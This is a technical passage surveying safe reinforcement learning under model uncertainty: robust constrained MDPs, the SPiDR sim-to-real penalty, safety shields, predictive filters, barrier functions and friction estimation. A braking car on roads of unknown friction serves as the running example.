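Suppose the slope of the road is unknown. An uphill road slows the car and reduces its reward, while a downhill road lengthens its stopping distance and raises its cost. A robust CMDP therefore evaluates reward on an uphill road and cost on a downhill one, even though the same road can't be both at once. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the problem this way, with a separate worst case for the reward and for each constraint.

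This breaks the multiplier method, which combines reward and cost into the single score R − λ(C − B). Say a policy earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 0 uphill, and 10 at a cost of 0.4 downhill. With a budget of 0.1 and a multiplier of 5, its score is 6.5 uphill and 8.5 downhill. An algorithm that looks for the model with the lowest score picks the uphill road and finds no cost there. It then lowers the multiplier, although the downhill cost is four times the budget.

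The algorithm in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) reduces the worst-case cost while that cost is over budget and otherwise increases the worst-case reward, instead of optimizing a combined score. Ganguly proves that it finds a policy that meets the constraint, with a reward within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The number of iterations grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many iterations.

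*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst model for a fixed policy may be computationally hard. An optimal policy may also have to change its rule over time, even if there are only two possible models. The mathematics is easier if the set allows a separate worst case for every state and action. For problems of this type without a cost constraint, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that some fixed policy is optimal and that every fixed policy has a fixed worst-case model. But such a set lets μ change from one speed to the next during the same stop, which makes the method more conservative.

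### Charging the policy for the sim-to-real gap

SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, avoids the search for a worst case. It keeps the average over random simulators but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. As and colleagues derive the penalty from a bound on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E_ξ[D_ξ]

The first term is the average cost in simulation. D_ξ is the distance between the next states that simulator ξ predicts and those that the real system produces, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one distribution into the other. If a simulator predicts 7.1 m/s after a second of braking and the real car is still moving at 9.0 m/s, the distance in speed is 1.9 m/s. L is the greatest rate at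 which expected future cost changes with the state.

The proof compares the simulator with the real system one step at a time. An error of D in the next state changes the expected future cost by at most L × D, and adding up these changes with discounting gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so if L is 0.1 per m/s, an average error of only 0.01 m/s per step can add about 0.1 to the bound.

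In the example with four surfaces, the average simulated cost is 0.2 and the cost on ice is 0.7. For the bound to hold on ice, the second term must be at least 0.5. The total is then at least 0.7, which is over the budget of 0.25, so the designer has to reject the policy.

The next step is to charge the agent for the gap during training. As and colleagues replace the cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × max_ξ D_ξ(s, a)

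so each action carries a penalty for the largest error that any of the simulators makes on it. Their safety theorem states that a policy which solves the penalised problem within budget in simulation also stays within budget on the real system. This follows from the bound, since the penalty is at least as large as the gap term.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, that the discrepancy is finite and that expected future cost changes gradually with the state under every policy. A braking car can violate the last condition. If braking is deterministic and a collision has a cost of 1, the expected cost of full braking jumps from 0 to 1 at the speed where the car can no longer stop in time, so no finite L can bound the rate of change. Random variation in braking smooths the jump, but L is still large if the variation is small.

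### Replacing the unknown gap with a variance

The designer can't calculate this penalty, because both L and D depend on the real system. SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement among simulators, much as an ensemble of learned models estimates epistemic uncertainty. From the same state and action, n simulators with random settings each produce a next state. The estimate v(s, a) is the variance of these n results, calculated for each state variable and summed:

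v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ)

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the settings of many simulators and, for each of them, a further n settings for the comparison.
2. Run the policy in all the main simulators in parallel.
3. At each step, try the chosen action from the current state in the n comparison simulators and calculate v.
4. Record c + λv as the cost of the step, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses (not the multiplier of the CMDP).
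5. Continue from the next state in the main simulator.
6. Pass the recorded runs to any ordinary CMDP algorithm.

Only the comparison and the penalty are new, so a team that already uses domain randomisation can keep the rest of its software. In three simulated tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of comparison simulators from 1 to 128. The policies stayed within budget whenever there were 8 or more, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

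A second theorem connects v to the true discrepancy. With high probability,

max_ξ D_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ don't depend on n except through logarithms. The number ε limits how far the real system, and each simulator, may be from the mixture of all the simulators. The paper measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real system can produce a next state that the mixture can't. The designer therefore still needs simulators that cover the real environment, as with any other uncertainty set.

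The theorem also requires a bounded state space and some spread in the sampled next states for every state and action. Its constants depend on the number of states, so it suits finite problems better than robots with continuous positions and speeds. Because each simulator supplies a random sample of the next state, v also includes ordinary randomness, and an action with a noisy result receives a penalty even when the probabilities are known exactly.

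### What the experiments found

In simulation, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks, with five training runs per task. The tasks involved a pole on a cart, three robots with legs, a point robot among hazards and a race car. In the test, they changed properties that training had held fixed or left out. For example, they lowered a friction setting for the four-legged robot that had been constant in training. The race car's test model included forces between tyre and road that its training model left out.

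SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, while training on one simulator and plain domain randomisation both failed. The team also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method by Queeney and Benosman that trains in a single simulator with pessimistic value estimates. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the cart and the legged robots, but only SPiDR kept the race car within budget. Plain domain randomisation still exceeded the race car's budget after the team widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, perhaps because no throttle setting reproduces a sliding tyre.

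The hardware tests used a small remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target, and its cost was its kinetic energy while in contact with an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. For the Go1, each step with a joint near the end of its range cost 1, because extreme joint angles can make the legs collide. The team trained in simulation only, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR met the cost budget on both machines. Domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the hardware.

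The extra caution reduced performance only slightly in these tests. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all ten trials without falling, though this result is still consistent with a fall rate of up to 26 per cent. RAMU's policy followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials, but it was trained without domain randomisation, and As and colleagues suggest that combining the two might work better.

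A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. On the race car, As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and 0 in simulation, and the cost on the real car fell but stayed too high. With a budget of 0, the CMDP algorithm found no policy that met the constraint even in training, so the comparison partly reflects a weakness of the algorithm. A smaller budget also restricts every action equally, including those whose effects the simulators predict well.

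### A less favourable comparison

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, ran a comparison with wider ranges of settings. They trained in 2,048 simulated environments and tested in 64 new ones, some outside the training ranges. One task was the point robot among hazards. In the other, an automated car followed a human-driven one, and the cost rose as a rear-end collision became more imminent. The policies trained in one simulator and those trained with domain randomisation met both budgets in training. The table gives the average test results.

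| Method | Hazards: reward | Hazards: cost (budget 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Robust training | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |

SPiDR had by far the lowest cost of the four in the hazard task, but it slightly exceeded the budget and earned about half as much reward as domain randomisation. Han and Feng report that it sometimes stopped the robot to avoid cost. They argue that a disagreement penalty becomes too conservative when the simulators differ widely, and note that As and colleagues had used much narrower ranges. Their own method, which also estimates the environment during operation, earned more reward at lower cost than SPiDR in both tasks.

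The driving results are less clear. SPiDR was the only method in the table to meet the budget, but its cost and that of domain randomisation both varied by about 4 on either side of the average. The rewards varied by well over 100. The friction coefficient never fell below 0.6, so the test included no snow or ice. Braking torque changed more, from 50–100 per cent of normal in training to 20–50 per cent in the test.

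The method in the last row trained against disturbed sensor readings. A robust CMDP trains against changes in how the car responds, so that row is not evidence for or against robust CMDPs.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) tested SPiDR on three more simulated benchmarks with 20 runs each, and it stayed within budget in all of them. It earned less reward than their own method, which checks each new policy against data from a safe policy already running in the target environment. Their method could use up to 10 million steps of this data, while SPiDR used none. They also had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each target environment.

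### Choosing the weight

The safety theorem requires λv to be at least as large as the true penalty, but λ depends on L and on the real discrepancy, which the designer doesn't know, so As and colleagues choose λ partly by trial. They record the typical size of v in training and select a range of λ that makes λv about as large as the cost. On the real system, they start with the largest λ in the range and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

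If the first value of λ is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the later trials are needed only to improve performance. Simulation can't confirm that the value is large enough, so the designer has to judge this from what they know about the simulator's accuracy. The final value is fitted to real data from the machine, so it is no longer a prediction. Each reduction in λ also uses up some of the slack, and one too many puts the policy over budget.

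A weight that works for one system gives little guidance for choosing the weight for another. A weight of 0.6 kept a simulated cart and pole within budget across several ranges of motor strength, while the real race car met its budget with a weight of 45. The scale of v is partly arbitrary because v adds variances in different units. Measuring speed in km/h instead of m/s multiplies the speed part of v by about 13, and shorter time steps shrink v.

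In simulation, As and colleagues checked the size of the penalty and found that its average was larger than the gap between training cost and test cost in all six tasks. This supports the method for those policies and test environments, but the penalty for individual actions could still be wrong.

### Sensitivity is different from danger

The braking car example shows how the penalty can apply to the wrong action. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 12 m ahead, and the simulators use friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares full braking with coasting, ignoring drag.

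| μ | Speed after 1 s of full braking | Impact speed with full braking | Impact speed when coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 m/s | No impact | 10 m/s |
| 0.6 | 4.1 m/s | No impact | 10 m/s |
| 0.3 | 7.1 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 0.1 | 9.0 m/s | 8.7 m/s | 10 m/s |

After one second of braking, the four speeds have a variance of about 7.0 (m/s)². Coasting leaves every car at 10 m/s, so the variance of their speeds is zero. SPiDR would penalise braking heavily and would not penalise coasting, even though braking prevents two of the four collisions and makes the others less severe.

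The ordinary cost still counts against coasting. At a cost of 1 per collision, coasting averages 1 and braking averages 0.5. But the penalty adds at least 7.0λ to braking, counting only the variance in speed over the first second, so coasting has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.07. If the designer follows the rule of thumb and makes the penalty for braking about as large as the cost of a collision, λ is 0.14 and braking totals 1.5, compared with 1 for coasting. One of the paper's CMDP algorithms switches to reducing cost whenever the policy exceeds the budget, and here it would push the policy towards coasting.

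With more room, the same penalty encourages good driving. A car 60 m from the obstacle can brake gently at 0.9 m/s² and stop within 56 m, even on ice. All four simulators predict the same result for gentle braking, so it carries no penalty, while a late, hard stop does. The trained policy would learn to brake early. The penalty becomes a problem when someone steps into the road too close for the car to stop gently.

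In the pole-and-cart task, sensitivity and danger largely coincide. There, As and colleagues found that v was highest for strong actions near the upright position, where a small error can topple the pole. Sensitivity and danger differ for a car in an emergency, where the strong action is safer even though its result is less certain.

The bound separates simulated cost, which covers the dangers that the simulators predict, from the discrepancy, which covers the cost they may have missed. The theory therefore doesn't treat disagreement as a measure of danger. Coasting has no discrepancy in this example, and its simulated cost of 1 is correct. Both actions exceed a budget of 0.25, and the penalised problem has no solution from this state. The safety theorem doesn't apply, so it gives no reason to prefer the action with the lower penalised cost.

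Zero variance causes a further problem if all the simulators omit the same thing. Suppose they all model the road as level, but the real one slopes downhill by 5 per cent. The coasting car gains about 0.5 m/s in a second, but because v is still zero, no choice of λ can produce a penalty. The variance theorem excludes this case by assuming that next states always have some spread, which As and colleagues consider a mild assumption because real systems are noisy.

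Noise makes it possible to penalize coasting, but the penalties for coasting and braking would be out of proportion. If random variation in speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, v is 0.01 for coasting and still about 7.0 for braking. A λ large enough to cover the 0.5 m/s error in coasting would make the penalty for braking about fifty times what the largest disagreement among the four simulators justifies. Adding slope to the random settings is better because v then responds to slope directly, but the designer must first think to include it.

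Tuning λ on the real system won't reveal a misplaced penalty, because the designer adjusts only one number to match one total cost. The result also depends on the road used for the trials. If the designer lowers λ on dry asphalt until the cost reaches the budget, the policy will be only as cautious as dry asphalt requires, and it may go far over budget on ice.

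## Checking each action while the system runs

A driving policy tuned on dry asphalt may propose a speed that is dangerous on ice. A safety filter can replace that action before the car takes it. The filter's only inputs are the current state and the proposed action, so a designer can add one to any policy, however it was trained.

The filter has to check that the car will still be able to stop after each action. Looking one step ahead isn't enough, because a car travelling at 15 m/s with 60 m of clear road can't hit anything in the next half-second, whatever it does.

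### One decision with 60 m of clear road

Suppose this car's policy proposes an action every 0.5 s, and the current proposal is to accelerate at 2 m/s². Half a second later, the car would be moving at 16 m/s with 52.25 m of road left. Each total in the table is the distance covered in that half-second plus the distance the car then needs to stop. An action passes if its total is at most 60 m.

| Action for the next 0.5 s | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.1 |
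|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 51.2 m | 73.0 m | 138.2 m |
| Hold speed | 45.7 m | 64.8 m | 122.2 m |
| Brake fully | 38.2 m | 57.3 m | 114.7 m |

If μ is at least 0.3, accelerating passes the check with almost 9 m to spare. If μ may be as low as 0.2, only braking passes. If it may be as low as 0.1, no action passes, because stopping could take 115 m. Full braking is still the best choice, but if μ is actually 0.1, the car would hit the obstacle at 10.4 m/s. To prevent this, the filter would have had to start braking 55 m earlier, which is 3.6 s at this speed. If the car can detect obstacles only 60 m ahead, the filter would have had to keep its speed below 10.8 m/s all along.

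A single wrong decision can be irreversible. If the filter uses a μ of 0.3 when the true value is 0.2, it lets the car accelerate. Even if the estimate is corrected half a second later and the car brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s.

For one car and one fixed obstacle, a formula is enough to check each action. For other systems, the designer can compute a table of safe states beforehand, search for a safe plan at every step, or limit how fast a measure of safety may fall.

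### Shields from a discrete model

A shield for a system with finitely many states starts from F(s, a), the set of all states that could follow when the agent takes action a in state s. For the car, the designer divides speed and distance into cells and puts into F(s, a) every cell that some μ in the range could produce. The computation then has three steps:

1. Mark every cell in which the car has hit the obstacle.
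2. Mark every cell in which each available action could lead to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new cells.

The remaining cells form the safe set, and an action passes if

F(s, a) ⊆ safe set

If the proposed action fails the check, the shield substitutes one that passes. Every cell in the safe set has at least one such action, so a car that starts in the set never leaves it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses this rule and notes that it usually needs a conservative model of the system. The guarantee fails if the designer leaves out of F a transition that the real road can produce.

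The grid also makes the shield somewhat more conservative. If each cell covers 1 m/s by 5 m, the cell containing the example car's state also includes speeds of almost 16 m/s, from which the car would need 65 m to stop when μ is 0.2. No action in that cell therefore counts as safe, although full braking would stop the actual car in 57 m. The shield has to brake earlier to keep the car out of the cell. Smaller cells reduce this effect, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

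The replacement action also affects performance. Common shields choose it without regard to the task, either by using a fixed fallback policy or by drawing actions at random until one passes the safety check. Jin and colleagues warn that a shield that waits until the last moment to intervene can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck before reaching its goal. Their shield intervenes if the policy could become unsafe within the next N steps. It then simulates the agent and the shield together to find which safe action will earn the most reward. In their grid-world experiments, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best route.

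### A budget for the probability of a violation

If every action has some small chance of ending in a collision, the computation above marks every cell and leaves nothing safe. The designer can instead limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to δ. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, begin by computing m(s), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

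m(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The usual way to solve this equation starts from zero and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would understate the danger. The team uses an algorithm that supplies an upper bound instead.

The agent starts with a violation budget b of δ. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new budget b(s′) to every state that might follow. Each new budget must be at least m(s′), and their expected value must not exceed the current one:

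E[b(s′)] ≤ b(s)

An unsafe state always needs a budget of 1. If the agent reached unsafe states with probability above δ, the expected budget would exceed δ, which the rule forbids. The shield therefore guarantees that this probability stays at or below δ, both during learning and for every policy the agent might learn.

Suppose the car has a budget of 0.02 and the road ahead is icy with probability 0.1. If the car holds its speed and meets ice, the best policy from there still crashes with probability 0.1. If it accelerates first, that probability is 0.3. On a dry road both probabilities are zero. Holding speed therefore uses 0.01 of the budget and accelerating uses 0.03. The shield blocks a policy that always accelerates here, but it allows one that accelerates half the time, because its average use of the budget is exactly 0.02.

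On small simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training. It also earned more reward than two standard CMDP algorithms in every task. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after the team left the coins out of the safety model. Learning took much longer when the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, because the shield blocked the direct route.

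These results assume that the agent knows every transition probability relevant to safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) call this a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. In the car example, the agent must know that the chance of ice is 0.1.

### Shielding with estimated probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the known probabilities with intervals estimated from samples. The agent must now satisfy the budget rule for the worst probabilities inside the intervals:

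E over a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ] ≤ b(s)

The team proves that, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield has a violation probability of at most δ. The designer can claim this bound with confidence 1 − δ_f, as in the earlier calculation for uncertainty sets. Under mild assumptions, and with m computed exactly, the shield also allows every policy that is safe for all the models in the set, so it is no stricter than the intervals require. An earlier shield for interval models was also safe, but overly conservative.

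The icy road example shows the drawback of using intervals. The table assumes that one trial in ten met ice and keeps the crash probabilities fixed. It uses 95 per cent intervals for a single probability, and a real shield's intervals would be wider.

| Trials | Interval for the chance of ice | How often the car may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2–31.7% | Never, and holding speed fails too |
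| 100 | 4.9–17.6% | 7% of the time |
| 1,000 | 8.2–12.0% | 33% of the time |
| Probability known | 10% | 50% of the time |

A designer who relied only on the 10 per cent estimate would let the car accelerate half the time in every row. If the true chance of ice were 15 per cent, the probability of a crash would then be 0.03, which is 50 per cent above the limit of 0.02.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) tested shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that used point estimates often earned high rewards, but it often missed the safety threshold when samples were few or moderate in number. The robust shield met the threshold whenever the team could build it, but with too few samples it earned less or could not be built at all. With more samples, its reward came close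 to that of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 18 per cent, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured rates.

Counts alone can't rule out a transition, so the designer must still know which transitions can occur or the smallest probability any of them can have. The team also sampled every state and action in a simulator of the true environment. Doing this on a real road would require deliberately braking too late. If the samples come from an imperfect simulator, the intervals account for sampling error but not for the difference between the simulator and the real environment.

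### Searching for a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter needs no table. At every step it searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, define it as the following problem, where a_RL is the action that the learned policy proposes and f̂ is the best available model:

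minimise ‖a₀ − a_RL‖ over a₀, …, a_N₋₁, subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)
- xᵢ and aᵢ stay within tightened limits at every step i
- the possible model error at (xᵢ, aᵢ) stays within an allowance
- x_N lies in a terminal safe set

The terminal safe set is a region where a known fallback policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it contains every state in which the car stands still short of the obstacle. The filter then works as follows:

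1. Solve the problem for N steps. If it has a solution, apply a₀ and discard the rest of the plan at the next step.
2. If it has no solution, solve it again with a shorter horizon, so that the new plan ends when the last successful one would have ended.
3. If the horizon has shrunk to zero, the system is in the terminal set, and the fallback policy takes over.

With a perfect model, step 2 always works because the remaining part of the last successful plan is itself a solution. With an imperfect model, the true state drifts away from the plan, and the filter needs a safety margin to keep a solution available. Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the limits at step i by a fraction

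εᵢ = ε(1 + √ρ + … + √ρⁱ⁻¹)

where ε is the margin for the first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back to its planned path, and a small value means quick recovery. In their example, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits are 2 per cent tighter after one step and 38 per cent tighter after twenty.

By their theorem, for every ε there is a model error small enough for the filter to keep the system safe at all times, with a chosen probability, provided that a plan exists at the start. The theorem doesn't give the size of that error, so the designer has to find it by simulating many models drawn from the current estimate and reducing the allowance until none of them breaks the limits. The theorem also assumes a system without random noise, so it covers epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

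Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright, with a limit 5 degrees past the top. The initial data covered only the region near the bottom. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds in total, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The test system had only two state variables, and the results are not evidence about rarer failures.

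In the braking example with a μ of 0.2, the smallest change to the proposed action is to brake at about 1.25 m/s², although the road allows 1.96 m/s². After that half-second step, the car has to brake fully until it stops just in front of the obstacle. A filter that changes the action as little as possible can therefore use up the whole distance to the limit, leaving only the margin to protect the car from model error. The filter must also plan far enough ahead to cover the whole stop, which takes almost 8 s on this road, or 16 decisions. If it plans only ten steps ahead, it finds no solution even when braking would work.

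Curi and colleagues avoid the search during operation. They train a fallback policy beforehand against the whole uncertainty set of models, and their filter then picks the action a closest to the proposal for which

max over f in the set of E[ C(f, π_fallback; x′) ] < ξ

Here x′ is the next state under model f, C is the expected future cost of following the fallback policy from there, and ξ is a limit. The filter only has to predict one step ahead because C covers everything after that. However, it considers only one way of recovering. If the fallback is braking, the filter would reject an action after which the car could avoid a crash only by swerving, while a filter that searches for a recovery might find the swerve. Both filters fail if the fallback policy doesn't work as planned, so that policy needs to be tested.

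### A filter for a drifting car

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) added a predictive filter to a car that drifts along a curved path with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. The study took place entirely in the CarSim vehicle simulator. Every 0.1 s, the agent chose the curvature of the path to follow and a value of μ for the tyre model in the car's low-level controller. The filter could change only the curvature.

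The filter looked for a smooth sequence of curvatures close to the agent's choice. Its limits were 1.5 m for the lateral deviation e from the path and 0.2 rad for the heading error ψ. It predicted both from

ė = V sin ψ

ψ̇ = β̇ + r − κV cos ψ / (1 − κe)

where κ is the curvature, V the speed, r the rate at which the car turns, and β the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Neither equation contains μ. The filter also held V, β and r constant over its ten prediction steps, so from the same measured motion it predicted the same path on ice as on dry asphalt. It had no terminal safe set and no margin for model error, so the theorem of Wabersich and Zeilinger doesn't apply to it.

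With the filter, the trained car still followed the path more accurately. Its average lateral deviation was 26.0 per cent lower and its average heading error was 41.7 per cent lower than without the filter. These figures come from an 18-second manoeuvre and do not count safety violations. Training took 19 h 15 min with the filter instead of 16 h 43 min, although the agent reached comparable performance in fewer episodes.

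Training was not safe. In early episodes, the filter made large corrections, but the car still drifted 5 m from the path, more than three times the filter's limit, and the episodes ended early. This is likely because the equations above hold the car's speed and turning rate constant, so the filter can't foresee a loss of grip. As training went on, the agent proposed smoother paths and the filter had less to correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a designer who is short of computing time could then leave the filter out, but this would remove the check on the agent's actions in unfamiliar situations.

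The agent learns whichever value of μ makes the controller follow the path best, because its reward depends on the path and heading errors, with a penalty if the controller fails to find a solution. The chosen value can also make up for other errors in the tyre model, so it isn't a measurement of the road's friction. Without the filter, letting the agent choose μ as well as curvature reduced the error in the car's drifting motion by 11.5 per cent. But a braking filter could not safely use the chosen value as the lower end of its friction range, because the reward does not require it to match the true friction.

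### Limiting how fast safety may fall

A control barrier function is a measure h(s) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows an action only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s)

where s′ is the predicted next state and η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can shrink at each step but never becomes negative. A small η makes the system slow down well before the boundary, while η = 1 only requires it to stay on the safe side.

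For the car, h can be the road left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2μg)

At 15 m/s with 60 m clear and a μ of 0.3, h is 21.8 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would reduce it to 8.8 m. With η = 0.5, the filter requires h to stay at or above 10.9 m, so it limits the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s². If μ is 0.2, h is only 2.7 m, and the filter makes the car brake at 1.6 m/s², compared with 1.25 m/s² under the predictive filter. This filter is smoother and leaves some room for error, but it makes the car slightly slower when μ is 0.3.

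Model error enters this inequality twice, because the filter uses a model to predict s′ and h itself contains the stopping distance. If the designer uses a μ of 0.3 on a road where it is 0.2, the filter computes a reserve of 21.8 m when the real one is 2.7 m. A margin on the next state can't correct this, because most of the error comes from the rest of the stop.

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use a barrier function with a learned model. They first train an ensemble of neural networks on recorded data to predict the change in the state as

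f(s) + g(s)a + noise

The action enters this formula linearly, which makes it easier to solve for a correction at every step. A braking tyre breaks the assumption at its limit, because pressing the pedal harder then adds no deceleration. During operation the filter takes the ensemble averages f̄, ḡ and σ̄, where σ̄ is the average size of the noise that the networks predict. It looks for the smallest correction to the action for which

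h(s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)a − zσ̄(s)) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ζ

The number z sets the width of the margin. The term ζ ≥ 0 relaxes the constraint, at a heavy penalty, when no action can satisfy it. On the road with a μ of 0.1, for instance, h is −55 m, and no brake could halve that deficit in half a second. The relaxed problem has a solution, but the car still crashes. Another network learns from past corrections, so the filter has less to correct over time.

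The team tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots that had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. They trained the model on a million recorded transitions and the policy over a million steps of interaction, with five runs per robot. CAPSULE had fewer violations than three CMDP algorithms with their budgets set to zero, and it earned comparable rewards. But it did not eliminate violations, and all the methods had many on the two-legged "half-cheetah". The counts come from test episodes after each training update, so they don't include violations during exploration.

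The margin in Narava and colleagues' constraint covers only part of the model error, although they describe the constraint as a safety guarantee that accounts for it. The margin is based on the average noise that the networks predict and leaves out how much their predictions differ. In the earlier example, five networks predicted speeds between 32 and 39 m/s for a car braking from 40 m/s, where they had no data. If each of them also predicted noise of 0.1 m/s, the margin with z = 2 would be 0.2 m/s, although the predictions are up to 7 m/s apart. The margin is therefore smallest, relative to the error, where the networks have the least data. To be cautious, the designer has to subtract the margin from the distance to an obstacle, but add it to the predicted speed when checking a speed limit.

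### A learned safety score

It is hard to write down h for a walking robot, because a small stumble may lead to a fall several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train an ensemble of networks to score how likely the robot is to stay upright for the next H steps. The training data must include falls, which the team stores separately so that the networks don't lose what they learned from them as the policy improves. The score replaces h in a barrier condition.

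To correct an action, the filter needs to know how the score would change with it. One version calculates this through a simulator's equations. Ju and colleagues warn that if the simulator differs from the real system, the correction can point in an inconsistent direction. Their other version learns the score for each state and action together, so it needs no simulator during operation. In both, the correction has a closed form:

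a* = a + g · max(0, c − gᵀa) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

Here g is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and c is the value that gᵀa must reach for the action to pass. σ is the spread of the ensemble's scores, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. If the networks agree, σ is zero and the filter makes the full correction. If σ²/λ equals ‖g‖², the filter makes only half the correction.

The filter therefore intervenes less strongly when the ensemble is uncertain, whereas a safety margin would make it intervene more strongly. This prevents an unreliable score from overriding the policy, and basing the score on the most pessimistic networks partly compensates for the weaker intervention. However, if a car were approaching what may be ice, the networks would probably disagree most when the car needs to brake.

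The team trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it with disturbed actions, pushes and uneven terrain. It succeeded more often than either a policy trained with domain randomisation alone or the same policy with a neural barrier function. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. With 50 steps the scores were harder to learn and often too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, so the filter intervened too much.

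Part of the improvement may come from training the policy with the filter in place. The team penalises the policy for proposing actions that the filter has to change, so it learns to propose fewer of them. A policy trained without the filter would enter unfamiliar states whenever the filter overrode it.

Like the learned models discussed earlier, a score based only on speed and distance doesn't distinguish ice from dry asphalt. The car needs some estimate of μ to brake less cautiously on the dry road, and shields that adapt to inferred dynamics need one too.

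## Estimating friction and other hidden parameters during operation

A filter that has to allow for ice limits the car to 9.9 m/s with 50 m of clear road. If the car could establish that μ is at least 0.5, the filter would allow 22.1 m/s. Standard sensors can't measure μ directly, so the car has to infer it. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, distinguish methods that examine the road surface, for example with a camera, from methods that examine how the car responds to it. They consider the response methods more accurate but warn that they tend to rely on tyre or vehicle models whose parameters can change.

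### What braking reveals

If a car brakes at a deceleration a on a level road without sliding, the friction coefficient μ is at least a/g, but we can't tell from this how much higher it is.

| Deceleration without sliding | Lowest possible μ | Safe speed with 50 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 | 10.0 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.31 | 17.3 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 0.51 | 22.4 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 0.71 | 26.5 m/s |

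Braking gently at 1 m/s² doesn't give a filter that already assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.1 any reason to raise its estimate. To justify driving at 22.4 m/s, the car has to brake at 5 m/s², which would make the tyres slide on snow.

Sliding is dangerous because braking and steering share the same grip. The combined horizontal force on a tyre can't exceed μ times its load. On a bend that needs 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a road with a μ of 0.3 leaves only 2.2 m/s² for braking, so a test at 3 m/s² could push the car out of its lane. On a straight road, the car behind could hit it during a hard test stop. The car can test its brakes safely only where it has room to spare. A designer can spread the tests over many trips, but that doesn't help a car that has just reached an unfamiliar road.

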